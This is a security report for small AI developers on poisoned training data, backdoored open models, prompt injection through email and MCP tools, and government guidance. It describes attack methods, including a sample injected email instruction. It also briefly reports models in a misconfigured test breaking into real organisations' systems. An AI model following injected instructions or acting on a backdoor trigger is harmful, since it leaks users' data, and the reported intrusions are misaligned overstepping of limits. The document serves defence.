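The main government guidance on this is *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet that the NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It covers three kinds of public data, each with its own weakness.

| Public data | How an attacker could poison it | Recommended check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
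| Published lists of web addresses | Buy expired domains on the list and replace their content, for about $1,000 or as little as $60 | Compare each download with a checksum made when the list was compiled | Content that was already bad at that time |
| Regular snapshots, such as Wikipedia's | Edit pages shortly before a snapshot; up to 6.5% of Wikipedia may be open to this | Randomise the order of the snapshot, or freeze edits until reviewers have seen them | Subtle edits that look correct to a reviewer |
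| General web crawls | Publish or change web pages | Trust only material that appears on many websites | A campaign that runs many websites |

The first route is cheap enough for amateurs to use. A state has an advantage mainly in the third, because it can pay people to run hundreds of plausible websites for years.

The agencies advise organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it. A small firm that adapts an existing model can follow this advice for its own data, but the base model's developer probably used a web crawl, so any poisoned data in that crawl may still affect the firm's model.

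Purchased data is more dangerous per document than web data, because developers use much less of it and rely on it to shape the model's behaviour. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who often produce fine-tuning data, although researchers have studied this risk less than web poisoning.

Checking a sample of the data can miss poisoned examples, just as checking a sample of chips can miss tampered ones. If ten of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads a random 5% has only a 40% chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognise a flaw that someone had tried to hide. A developer can reduce the risk by splitting an order between suppliers and having each check a sample of the other's work.

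### Propaganda written for models

A state that wants models to repeat its version of events could publish large numbers of articles in the hope that developers will collect them as training data. The agencies treat deliberately false information in training data as a form of poisoning and recommend checking facts and tracing sources.

The best-known claim concerns Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found that four chatbots repeated false claims in only about 5% of their answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%. The researchers suspected that the cause was a shortage of reliable coverage of the subjects they asked about, rather than successful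 manipulation.

There is fairly good evidence that propaganda reaches some chatbot answers, but only weak evidence that it gets there through training. Neither result shows that the models absorbed it during training, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article published that morning. To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to switch off web search and, ideally, compare a model trained on the articles with one trained without them.

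The 250-document result doesn't settle the question either. The trigger in that experiment was an unusual string, so the model learned little about it from the clean data. A false claim about a major war has to compete with a huge number of other documents on the same war. False claims about an obscure official or a small town would be easier to plant, because a few hundred articles might make up most of the training data on the subject.

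### Altered copies of open models

Instead of poisoning data, a state could offer developers a model that already has a backdoor. Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026) names China, Russia and North Korea among the attackers that companies have to protect public AI tools from. But the backdoors described here are researchers' demonstrations, not state operations.

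The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the model ran inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex and encountered the trigger, it leaked the project's login credentials, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. The model's architecture seems to matter little. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes adding backdoors to five open models with different architectures, all of which otherwise behaved normally.

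In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked a component that has only recently appeared in large open models. This component, called "gated memory", looks up short sequences of tokens in a large table of learned values, and a gate controls how strongly those values affect the rest of the calculation. The researchers altered only the weights that process the table's output, leaving the table and the main network unchanged. The altered weights make up 0.019% of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights.

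The table below gives the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled in two standard tests. The researchers trained a separate altered copy for each test.

| Model and prompt | HarmBench, 115 requests | AdvBench, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

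These are small tests, and the backdoor worked only about half the time. In a tiny model of 14.2 million weights that the researchers built to study the mechanism, the trigger worked in 96.6% of cases. When they replaced the values retrieved from memory with clean ones, success fell to 0.15%, so the attack depended on the memory. A developer that verified only the main network, or only the memory table, would have accepted the altered Qwen model.

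The files supplied with a model's weights can be dangerous too. Developers have often distributed models as Pickle files, which can run a hidden program as soon as someone opens them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that tampered code supplied with a model can steal secrets, such as passwords for online services, from a firm's fine-tuning data, even when the firm trains on its own machines.

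### Can testing find a backdoor?

Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger. One of the altered Qwen copies answered 84 of 100 simple factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Guessing the trigger is also unlikely to work. The trigger in this experiment consisted of three letters and four digits, so even a tester who knew that format would face 176 million combinations, which would take more than five years to try at one per second.

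Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for traces of the backdoor inside the model, announced in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). It relies on three signs, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). A poisoned model tends to reveal memorised pieces of its poisoned training data. The trigger produces an unusual internal pattern and makes the model's output much less random. Approximate versions of the trigger may also work, so a searcher need not find the exact one. The scanner extracts memorised text, scores suspicious phrases and produces a ranked list of possible triggers.

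The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through someone else's API. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it would probably be worse at detecting a backdoor that writes a different flaw into each program. The third sign isn't dependable either, because Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models mostly ignored phrases that only resembled the trigger.

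A backdoor may also be inactive at the time of the test. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a backdoor in image models that works only after the victim adapts the model with a common, low-cost method. Of the six published defences the researchers tried, two classified all six poisoned models as clean, and others missed most of the backdoors or left the model barely usable. After adaptation, the trigger worked close to 99% of the time. These figures may not hold for language models, but a developer that adapts a downloaded model should repeat its tests afterwards.

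Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) concludes that the industry lacks reliable tools for detecting backdoors, and calls for independent auditors. Semgrep sells security products, but the research supports its conclusion. Research on removing backdoors is also new. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an August 2026 study as the first systematic one for AI agents. Scanning is still worthwhile because a warning gives the developer something to investigate, but a clean result is poor evidence that a model is safe.

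### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

A state can also misuse an unaltered model by controlling its input. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of tokens, and it has no fully reliable way to separate instructions from other text. Prompt injection exploits this. For example, an email might contain a line in white text telling an office assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. An agent with mailbox access could send the invoices, whereas a chatbot without tools could only give a bad answer.

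Agents that developers use for defence are also at risk. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that were checking outside software for security problems. Instructions scattered through the software's source code led the agents to run an attacker's program on the user's machine. A firm that uses an agent to inspect suspicious code should therefore run the agent on a separate machine with no stored passwords and no access to the company's network.

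Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that have adopted it. If a user asks for help with a trip, for example, the model writes a structured request for flights. A program called an MCP client passes this request to an MCP server, which runs the right tool and returns the result to the model. The model also reads a description of each tool to select which one to use. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a tool's description or its results.

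The NSA examined the protocol in a May 2026 sheet, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The protocol makes authorisation optional, sets no rules for when access tokens must expire, and leaves most decisions about logging to whoever builds the server. A server that a user has already approved can often gain new abilities without further approval. According to its own documentation, the protocol can't enforce its security principles.

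In one demonstration, researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that already used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool description caused the agent to expose the user's messages. The description was harmless at installation and changed only after the server's second use, so a check at installation would have found nothing. In another case, the GitHub server gave tools access to all of a user's code repositories, which let a malicious tool copy private code into a public repository. Some systems choose tools by name alone, so an attacker could substitute a malicious tool with the same name.

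These attacks can also spread, because one agent's output often becomes another's input. If the first agent copies a hidden instruction into its summary, the second may follow it, even though it never read the original page.

### Recording where data and models came from

A provenance record shows where each piece of data or model came from, who changed it and when. The agencies recommend keeping these records in a signed, append-only log. If a supplier is later found to be compromised, the developer can find every model that used that supplier's data. Without these records, the developer might have to distrust all its models.

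A small firm can start with a spreadsheet that lists each dataset and model with its exact version, download address, date and the person responsible. The spreadsheet should also identify models trained on another model's output, because faults can pass from one model to the next.

The record can't show whether the source was honest. The agencies also advise buyers to ask suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. This puts some pressure on suppliers to check, but a supplier unaware of a well-hidden backdoor can still truthfully sign the certification.

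### Checksums and signatures

A developer can use a checksum, the same kind of fingerprint that confidential computing uses to check software, to confirm that a download matches the original. But an attacker who takes over the download page can replace the checksum along with the file. The attacker can't forge a digital signature in the same way, because producing one requires the publisher's secret key. The agencies recommend signing the original data and every later revision, with signatures that resist quantum computers.

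Fogel and colleagues built a checker that compares all parts of a model with a list signed by its publisher. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one. A developer should check the supporting code as well as the weights, and repeat the check whenever it loads the model, in case someone has changed the files since the download.

Signatures don't detect anything malicious that was added before the publisher signed the model, such as a backdoor from poisoned training data or a dishonest employee. They also fail if someone steals the signing key. Many publishers don't sign their models at all. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record a missing signature as an open risk, according to Help Net Security. A small firm that uses an unsigned model anyway can at least compare checksums from two independent download sites.

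### Filtering training data

Filtering is meant to remove bad documents before training. The agencies suggest looking for statistical oddities, removing duplicates and checking facts, but they call filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" because no method is reliable enough to prescribe.

An imperfect filter can still be very useful if an attack needs a minimum number of documents. Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 poisoned documents and the filter removes 95% of them. Only 50 remain, fewer than the 100 that failed in the October 2025 study. To get 250 through, the attacker would have to plant 5,000, which would be easier to notice.

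Filters work best against crude poison, such as the random text in that study. They can miss well-written propaganda or code with one subtle flaw. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2025 method that teaches a model a chosen response without including that response in the training data, so a filter searching for the response would find nothing. Stricter filters catch more poison but also discard more good data. A filter that wrongly removed 1% of a billion documents would discard ten million.

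The agencies advise adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but the October 2025 study, published five months later, found that much more clean data made little difference. They also suggest that an abrupt change in a model's performance may indicate an attack, while a gradual one is more likely to be natural. But a backdoor may cause neither kind of change, because the model performs normally until the trigger appears in its input.

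### Separating the training systems

Separation means that only the people and programs that need to change the training data, code or weights can do so. New downloads go first to a machine that has no network connection and stores no passwords, where staff can check them and convert Pickle files to a format that can't run programs. The agencies also advise developers to verify the signature on their training database before each run, and to stop if the check fails.

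Preventing sabotage requires restricting who can change the weights and anything used to produce them, whereas controls against theft mostly restrict who can read the weights. A junior engineer who can't open the weights may still be able to add a file to the training data. The developer should therefore extend two-person approval to changes in the training data, and check each saved version of the model against its recorded checksum before using it.

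Checksums can't protect the weights during training, because training changes them at every step. To investigate a suspicious run, the developer can repeat part of it from an earlier saved version of the model with the same data and compare the results, although small differences are normal. Separation also doesn't protect against poison in approved data, and it may fail against two colluding employees or tampered hardware.

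### Limiting what tools can do

Developers should assume that some injected instructions will work. If a filter catches 99% of them and an attacker sends 500 emails that each contain one, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99%. Developers therefore have to limit what an agent can do if it follows an injected instruction.

The NSA recommends running each tool in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with access only to the files and networks the tool needs. Tools that handle public data should be separate from those that handle private data, and outgoing connections should go only to approved addresses, as for other agents. The agency also advises checking every tool's input and output, logging each use, and scanning the company network for MCP servers that staff have set up without permission. It suggests signing messages, but a signature only confirms who sent a message, so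 a trusted server may still pass on a poisoned web page.

An attacker can steal data through injected instructions only if the agent reads outside material, has access to secrets and can send information out. A developer can often remove one of these abilities. For example, an agent that reads customers' emails could draft replies without being able to send them.

Asking the user to approve risky actions also helps, but as with two-person approval, it works only if the requests are few enough for the user to read. A firm should require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, making payments or publishing code, and show the user exactly what the agent is about to do.

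Tool permissions can't stop an agent from misusing an action it is allowed to take. A hidden instruction or a backdoor can cause an agent that is allowed to edit a company's code to introduce a flaw without exceeding its permissions. The company then depends on a human reviewer or an independent test to find the flaw before the code goes into use.

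## Finding and using government guidance

Much of the public advice on poisoned data, AI agents and copying comes from agencies that also spy on other countries. The NSA, for example, intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. It therefore knows a lot about how states steal secrets, but it can share only part of that with commercial developers.

### How an intelligence agency writes for the public

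Suppose an agency is reading a foreign spy service's messages and learns that the service has hacked a supplier to get the names of engineers at a particular AI company. The service's officers plan to approach those engineers while posing as recruiters. The agency includes all of this in a secret report. In a public version, it might say only that foreign spies sometimes pose as recruiters, and advise companies to be careful with unexpected job offers.

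The public version leaves out the company, the supplier, the timing and the source of the information, because the spy service could infer from any of these that someone is reading its messages. An agency may also withhold a software flaw that has no patch yet, or the name of a victim who wants privacy. The public version usually keeps the advice itself, but without the missing details, a developer that can carry out only three of ten recommended measures can't tell which three matter most this year.

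Agencies can put secret material in a classified annex, a separate part of the document that only people with the right clearance may read. Within a single report, they can use a tear line, below which is a summary that omits sources and methods. The recipient can pass on this summary to people who aren't allowed to see the rest.

Readers of the public text have to take much of the evidence on trust, but they can still judge the recommended measures, because whether those measures work does not depend on the secret evidence.

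### Who can receive a briefing

To see classified information in the United States, a person generally needs a security clearance and a reason to know that particular information. The government grants clearances after a background check. A government agency, or a contractor that already handles classified information, has to sponsor a company or individual for clearance, usually for a specific contract. A company that wants to keep classified material also needs approved rooms and computers.

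Having one employee with a security clearance gives a small firm only limited help. If she learns at a briefing that spies have compromised a supplier, she may have to tell her engineers to stop using it without explaining why. A tear line, an unclassified summary of the intelligence, would give her something to show them.

The largest laboratories can expect more direct help. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It directs officials including the defence secretary and the NSA's director to work with companies on protocols against the theft, copying or compromise of advanced models, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). It also tells agencies such as the FBI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI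 companies. A commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an existing arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic, in which AI specialists with security clearances help test and harden commercial models for national security uses.

A firm of thirty people is unlikely to get such treatment unless its model does something the government badly needs or fears. It can still read public documents, attend unclassified briefings, and act on any warning the FBI chooses to give it. It may also benefit indirectly through its cloud provider, because a large provider with staff who hold security clearances can block an attacker for all its customers without telling them how it identified the attacker. A small firm should therefore ask a prospective provider whether it receives government threat warnings and how it uses them.

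### Whom the NSA's centre serves

The NSA founded its AI Security Center, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, in September 2023. It did so after an NSA study identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. Kraus (2026) writes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the defence act passed a year before the current one gave the centre its legal basis.

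According to its web page, the centre exists to promote the secure development and use of AI in national security systems and the defence industrial base. National security systems are the government computers that handle intelligence, military command and similar work, and the defence industrial base is the companies that supply the military. A start-up that checks shipping contracts for commercial customers falls outside that purpose, although the NSA also invites industry, national laboratories and universities to work with the centre. The start-up can use what the centre publishes, but it has no particular claim on the staff's time, and the documents may be written for organisations with a security department, which it lacks.

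If the start-up wins a defence contract, it can use some free services that the NSA offers defence contractors, such as blocking connections to known malicious web addresses. But another part of the 2026 defence act requires cyber and physical security standards for the AI that the Defense Department adopts, and Kraus points out that these will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. A small firm should find out what meeting them would cost before it bids.

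The people to contact may also change. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026), drawing on other outlets' unnamed sources, describes an NSA reorganisation that was due to begin in October 2026 and finish in January 2027. One of the new mission centres would focus on AI.

### The law that orders guidance against theft

On 18 December 2025 the U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), ordered the NSA's director to develop guidance for defending AI "from technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The guidance must identify the weaknesses specific to advanced AI, the parts of the supply chain and development process that would most help a hostile state, and strategies for preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks.

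Two earlier bills would have given the director less discretion. U.S. House members introduced H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), in June. S.3202, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), followed in the Senate in November and had not become law by February 2026.

| | Section 6601, now law | S.3202 | H.R. 3919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Hostile states | States and other attackers with large resources | States and other attackers with large resources |
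| Talks with AI developers | Optional | Compulsory, including visits to their facilities | Compulsory, including visits to their facilities |
| Advice on protecting weights | Not mentioned by name | Compulsory | Part of a plan for a hypothetical government project |
| Unclassified text | Director decides | Detailed best practices | General guidelines and best practices |
| Classified text | Director decides | Optional annex, plus material for briefing service providers | Optional annex |
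| Reports to Congress | None in this section | After 180 and 365 days | After 90 and 270 days |

Under Section 6601, the director "shall publish" the guidance, but may do so "at unclassified or classified levels" and for whichever companies the director considers appropriate. This would probably allow a classified document that only a few large laboratories see, even though "publish" suggests a public one.

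The law sets no deadline either. If Congress had passed S.3202 on the same day, the NSA would have had to deliver its first progress report by mid-June 2026 and a final report, with a public version, by 18 December 2026.

Leaving the director this freedom makes some sense, because attackers could learn from a detailed account which defences to expect, and a fixed deadline can lead to a thin document. But RAND has already published hundreds of controls for protecting weights, so the government would reveal little by recommending similar ones. The parts that need secrecy are mostly the evidence and the names. S.3202 handled this sensibly by requiring open advice and allowing a closed annex. Section 6601 allows the director to do the same, but small developers have no guarantee that the director will.

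Unlike the other two texts, H.R. 3919 would also have required the NSA to say which levels of security, if any, a developer could reach only with substantial government involvement. An honest answer would help a small firm decide which models it should not try to train alone.

### Has the guidance appeared?

As of early December 2026, none of the fifteen newest titles in the NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* matched the guidance. The September advisory covers distillation, which is one form of theft, and an October sheet covers preparing for incidents in AI training and evaluation. Neither is general guidance on protecting a model from nation-state attackers.

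This is only weak evidence that the NSA hasn't written the guidance, which could have a different title or a restricted readership. The public list is also incomplete. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026), the NSA released a sheet called "Best Practices for Cyber Hygiene" in late August or September. In early December, the list didn't include it among the documents from those months.

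The centre's past guidance gives a rough idea of how long such work takes. In April 2024 the NSA (2024) announced plans for guidance on several subjects, including data security, model security, testing and incident response. The data security sheet took 13 months, appearing in May 2025 (NSA, 2025), and the incident sheet took 30, appearing in October 2026. If the guidance on theft takes as long, counting from December 2025, it will appear between January 2027 and June 2028. Two examples are a poor basis for a forecast, and a developer shouldn't put off its own plans until the guidance arrives.

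### What the 2027 intelligence bill would add

Congress has been considering giving the centre more work. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 3 to advance its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), according to JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*. The bill reached the full Senate in May 2026 as S.4615, and two of its sections matter to developers.

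Under section 704, the centre would offer a government-subsidised research test-bed, a secure environment where company and university researchers could test other firms' models before release, if those firms agreed. The centre would share what it learned with the models' vendors as voluntary security guidance. A small security company could benefit as a researcher, but the test-bed is meant to attract "vendors of leading commercial models". The drafters numbered the section's paragraphs as if section 6601 did not exist, so the numbering would need correcting.

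Section 701 of a bill before the U.S. Congress would create a three-year pilot programme for sharing intelligence with AI companies through tear lines, summaries and staff with security clearances. Participants would have to develop, deploy or operate AI models or the infrastructure behind them, and already supply an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. That would exclude most small commercial developers.

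The section's secrecy rule could also hurt firms outside the programme, because participants could not share the intelligence with them without the NSA's permission. Suppose a large laboratory learned through the programme that hackers were inside the network of a small company that prepares its training data. The laboratory could protect itself by cutting the connection, but it would have to ask the NSA before warning the supplier. The NSA should be able to give that permission within hours, since the Mercor breach showed that a breach at a supplier can also affect the laboratory.

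Neither section was law by the end of November. The House intelligence committee had approved its own version, which would write the centre into law and expand it, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026). Section 6601 became law as part of the annual defence act, so these provisions may take the same route. But Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the current defence bill's future as uncertain after the November elections. Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026) reported on 28 November that Congress was still negotiating the final text. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January lapses.

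### Reading one document closely

The centre's first publication, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, shows how far such guidance can help a small firm. The NSA released it on 15 April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

The NSA wrote the sheet for owners of national security systems and for defence companies that run AI systems "designed and developed by an external entity". It added that the advice applies to anyone who brings AI into a managed environment, especially a valuable one that faces serious threats. The main reader is therefore a buyer of AI. A firm that downloads an open model, adapts it and runs it on its own servers is partly in a buyer's position. A developer that trains a model from scratch will find little in the sheet about protecting a training run or its checkpoints.

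To protect model weights, the sheet recommends hardening the interfaces that lead to them, so that theft takes more effort, and having APIs return only the data a task needs. It suggests hardware protection where feasible, for example by disabling unneeded communication features and guarding against side channels. It also recommends isolating the stored weights, for example in a separate enclave or with a hardware security module. These modules are tamper-resistant devices that usually hold encryption keys, not files of many gigabytes, so the practical approach for a large model is to encrypt the weights and keep only the key in the module.

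All of this is sound and fits RAND's recommendations. But the sheet doesn't specify how many people should have access, how much data may leave the network or which class of attacker the measures should stop. Readers have to decide these things themselves, and the right-hand column below gives examples of how a firm of thirty people might do so.

| Advice in the sheet | What it leaves open | A rule the firm could check |
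|---|---|---|
| Harden access to the weights | Who may read or copy them | Only the program that serves customers can read the file, and any copy needs approval from two named people |
| Return only necessary data | How much is necessary | Customers get text without token probabilities, unless the firm has approved an exception |
| Protect the hardware where feasible | What is feasible in a rented data centre | The provider confirms in writing who can use the remote-management functions |
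| Isolate the stored weights | What to isolate them from | The weights are in a separate cloud account that staff laptops can't reach |

The guidance is vague because seven agencies in five countries had to agree on the text, and because it had to suit organizations as different as a navy and a small software supplier. A precise limit on outgoing data would be wrong for many of these organizations and might soon be out of date. However, general wording is least useful to readers with the least expertise. A large company can have specialists work out which settings an instruction such as "harden" requires, while a firm with one security employee may believe it has followed the advice when it has changed very little.

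### What other governments offer

The English-speaking allies often publish guidance jointly. In April 2026, for example, the cyber agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released guidance on AI agents for critical infrastructure and defence. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, reports that the guidance advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and keep reassessing the threats. A developer gains little by reading each country's copy of a joint document, but each country also publishes material of its own.

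Britain's guidance is the most useful to a developer. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led work on the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, published in November 2023 and endorsed by the US and many other countries. Unlike the NSA's April 2024 information sheet, the guidelines are for people who build AI systems, including systems based on someone else's model. They cover design, development, deployment and operation, and warn that an attacker can reproduce a model either by stealing its weights or by querying it.

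In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice with 13 principles. It assigns duties to developers, operators of AI systems and those who look after the data, which makes it easier to divide responsibilities in a contract. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification and later into a European standard, EN 304 223, so customers in several countries can ask a supplier to meet the same requirements. For a firm with one security employee, though, documenting every requirement could take time away from fixing weaknesses.

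The NCSC and the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the security service MI5, also publish advice for start-ups called *Secure Innovation*. It covers subjects that tend to get little attention in AI guidance, such as investors with hidden backers, business travel and new employees. The two bodies ask founders to decide which assets matter most and to make someone at the top of the company responsible for security, and a company of thirty people could discuss most of the advice in an afternoon.

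Australia and Canada have good basic security advice that isn't specific to AI. The Australian Signals Directorate's Essential Eight covers measures such as updates, backups and limits on administrator accounts, with levels that let a firm improve in stages. Canada's cyber centre publishes baseline controls for organisations with fewer than 500 employees, meant to provide most of the benefit for a small part of the effort. Since 2024, Canada's security intelligence service has also had wider legal powers to share information outside the government to help organisations resist threats, so a Canadian firm may be able to learn more than the public advice contains.

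The European Union has gone furthest in making security compulsory. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training is commonly estimated to take six calculations per weight for every token of data, so training a model of 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴, less than two-thirds of the threshold. Most small developers will therefore stay well below it, and the duty will apply to them only if regulators designate their model for other reasons.

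| Guidance | Main readers | Value to a firm of thirty |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Defence organisations that run bought-in AI | Moderate: sound advice, but few details |
| NCSC, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | Developers of AI systems | High as a list of questions; no order of priority |
| British code of practice and EN 304 223 | Developers, operators and data custodians | Moderate: helpful for contracts, heavy on paperwork |
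| NCSC and NPSA, *Secure Innovation* | Founders of technology start-ups | High: short and practical, but with little about models |
| Australia, Essential Eight | Organisations of any size | High for laptops and accounts; low for AI servers |
| Canada, baseline controls | Organisations with fewer than 500 employees | High for deciding what to do first; nothing on weights |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the largest models | Low, unless the firm nears the threshold |

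### Does following the guidance help?

It is hard to measure how many developers follow this guidance, because most of it is voluntary and they don't have to report whether they do. Public endorsement isn't proof either, because a company can endorse a principle without carrying it out.

The British certificate scheme Cyber Essentials offers some evidence that basic measures work. It covers five technical controls, such as firewalls and prompt updates, and the NCSC states that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. This may be partly because careful firms are more likely to seek the certificate. The claims also mostly concern ordinary crime, so the figure can't show how well the controls would work against an intelligence service.

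For AI guidance, it is easier to check whether the advice was correct. Later research undermined the NSA's advice to dilute poisoned data, and the TEE.fail attack undermines NIST's recommendation to use confidential computing to protect against a site's own operators. Expert agencies can be wrong or out of date in a field that changes this fast, so a developer should check the date of any technical recommendation and look for newer research before spending much to follow it.

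The simplest advice has lasted better. The SamSam and LastPass attackers both used flaws for which patches had been available for years. The NSA's sheet on cyber hygiene starts with an inventory of the network, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and security updates. As ExecutiveGov reports, the agency warns that these practices don't cover every kind of attack. They wouldn't stop a bribed engineer, for example. But they are cheap, and they force a state to use something better than a well-known flaw.

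### Choosing what to read

The NSA's public list contains about 280 documents, spread over 19 pages of up to fifteen each. At an hour per document, one person would need seven working weeks to read them all. Only two of the fifteen newest titles concern AI, but others are relevant to a small developer. One is a quick-reference list of questions to ask suppliers about quantum-resistant encryption. Another sets minimum requirements for a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a program.

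Starting from a decision the firm has to make is quicker than starting from the list. A firm about to connect an agent to its customers' mailboxes needs the NSA's May 2026 sheet on the Model Context Protocol, and one choosing a data centre needs the NIST draft. Before reading further, the security employee should check whom the document is for, whether it is a draft, and whether a newer version exists. She can then record which recommendations the firm accepts, who will carry out each one and by what date, and why it rejected the others. The firm can use this record if a customer or new employee later asks, for example, why it has no shielded room.

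## Testing the protection and responding to a suspected theft

A firm can carry out every recommendation it has accepted and still be wrong about its defences. In 2026 Anthropic ran tests in which it told its models that they were in an offline simulation. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that three models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Trying to open an outside website from one of the test machines would have revealed the mistake.

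### Hiring attackers

A red team is a group of specialists a firm pays to attack it. The firm gives them a goal, such as copying a dummy file stored next to the weights, and tells as few employees as possible, so that the defenders react as they normally would. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends red-teaming for security because the testers look for unexpected weaknesses and combine several small ones, which a checklist can't do.

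The test should also measure how long the firm takes to react, because an alarm achieves little if the person who sees it has to wait until after the weekend for permission to disconnect a server. ExecutiveGov reports that CISA ran this kind of test on two organisations and concluded that processes and communication matter as much as tools in catching a break-in early.

A firm learns much less from a red team's failure than from its success, which shows that a route exists. Even if every attempt had a 45% chance of success, five independent attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. Five testers working for four weeks put in only 20 person-weeks, compared with 5,200 for RAND's standard state operation, in which a hundred specialists work for a year. The testers also can't lawfully tap a telecoms cable or threaten an engineer's family.

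A firm can partly make up for this by giving the testers an engineer's laptop and password, or control of one server, and seeing whether the next layer of security stops them. This imitates an attack by a state that has used a zero-day or recruited an employee, without anyone having to find a zero-day. It is probably the best use of a small testing budget for a developer worried about state attackers.

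### Auditing against a list of controls

An auditor checks a firm's practices against a list of controls, such as RAND's 262 for SL3. To check two-person approval, for example, the auditor can pick ten copies of the weights that staff made last year and ask to see both approval signatures for each. This can reveal neglected rules that a red team would not come across.

Auditors usually check a sample of controls. If each of the 262 controls had a 98% chance of working, about five would be broken on average, but an auditor who tested 40 at random would still have a 45% chance of finding nothing wrong. Even a perfect score shows only that the firm follows the list of controls, which may not cover the attack route that a state chooses.

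The more an auditor sees, the more an audit can be trusted. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Even those levels would not rule out a spy who had also deceived the company. The study compares this with financial auditing, where the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors promise much less. It also warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so a company should repeat the relevant checks after any major change to its systems.

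An auditor who knows where the weights are and which controls are weak also becomes a target. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, advises developers to give outside evaluators only the access and data they need, but not to use security as a reason to block safety-critical tests. A firm can, for instance, show an auditor its network plans on site instead of emailing them.

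### Decoys and rehearsed thefts

Decoy files can detect a real intruder, rather than a hired tester. Suppose a network holds one real copy of the weights and four fakes, each with an alarm. A thief who opens the five files in random order has an 80% chance of opening a fake first. But a patient spy would watch which servers the engineers use and go straight to the real copy, and an insider may already know which one is real.

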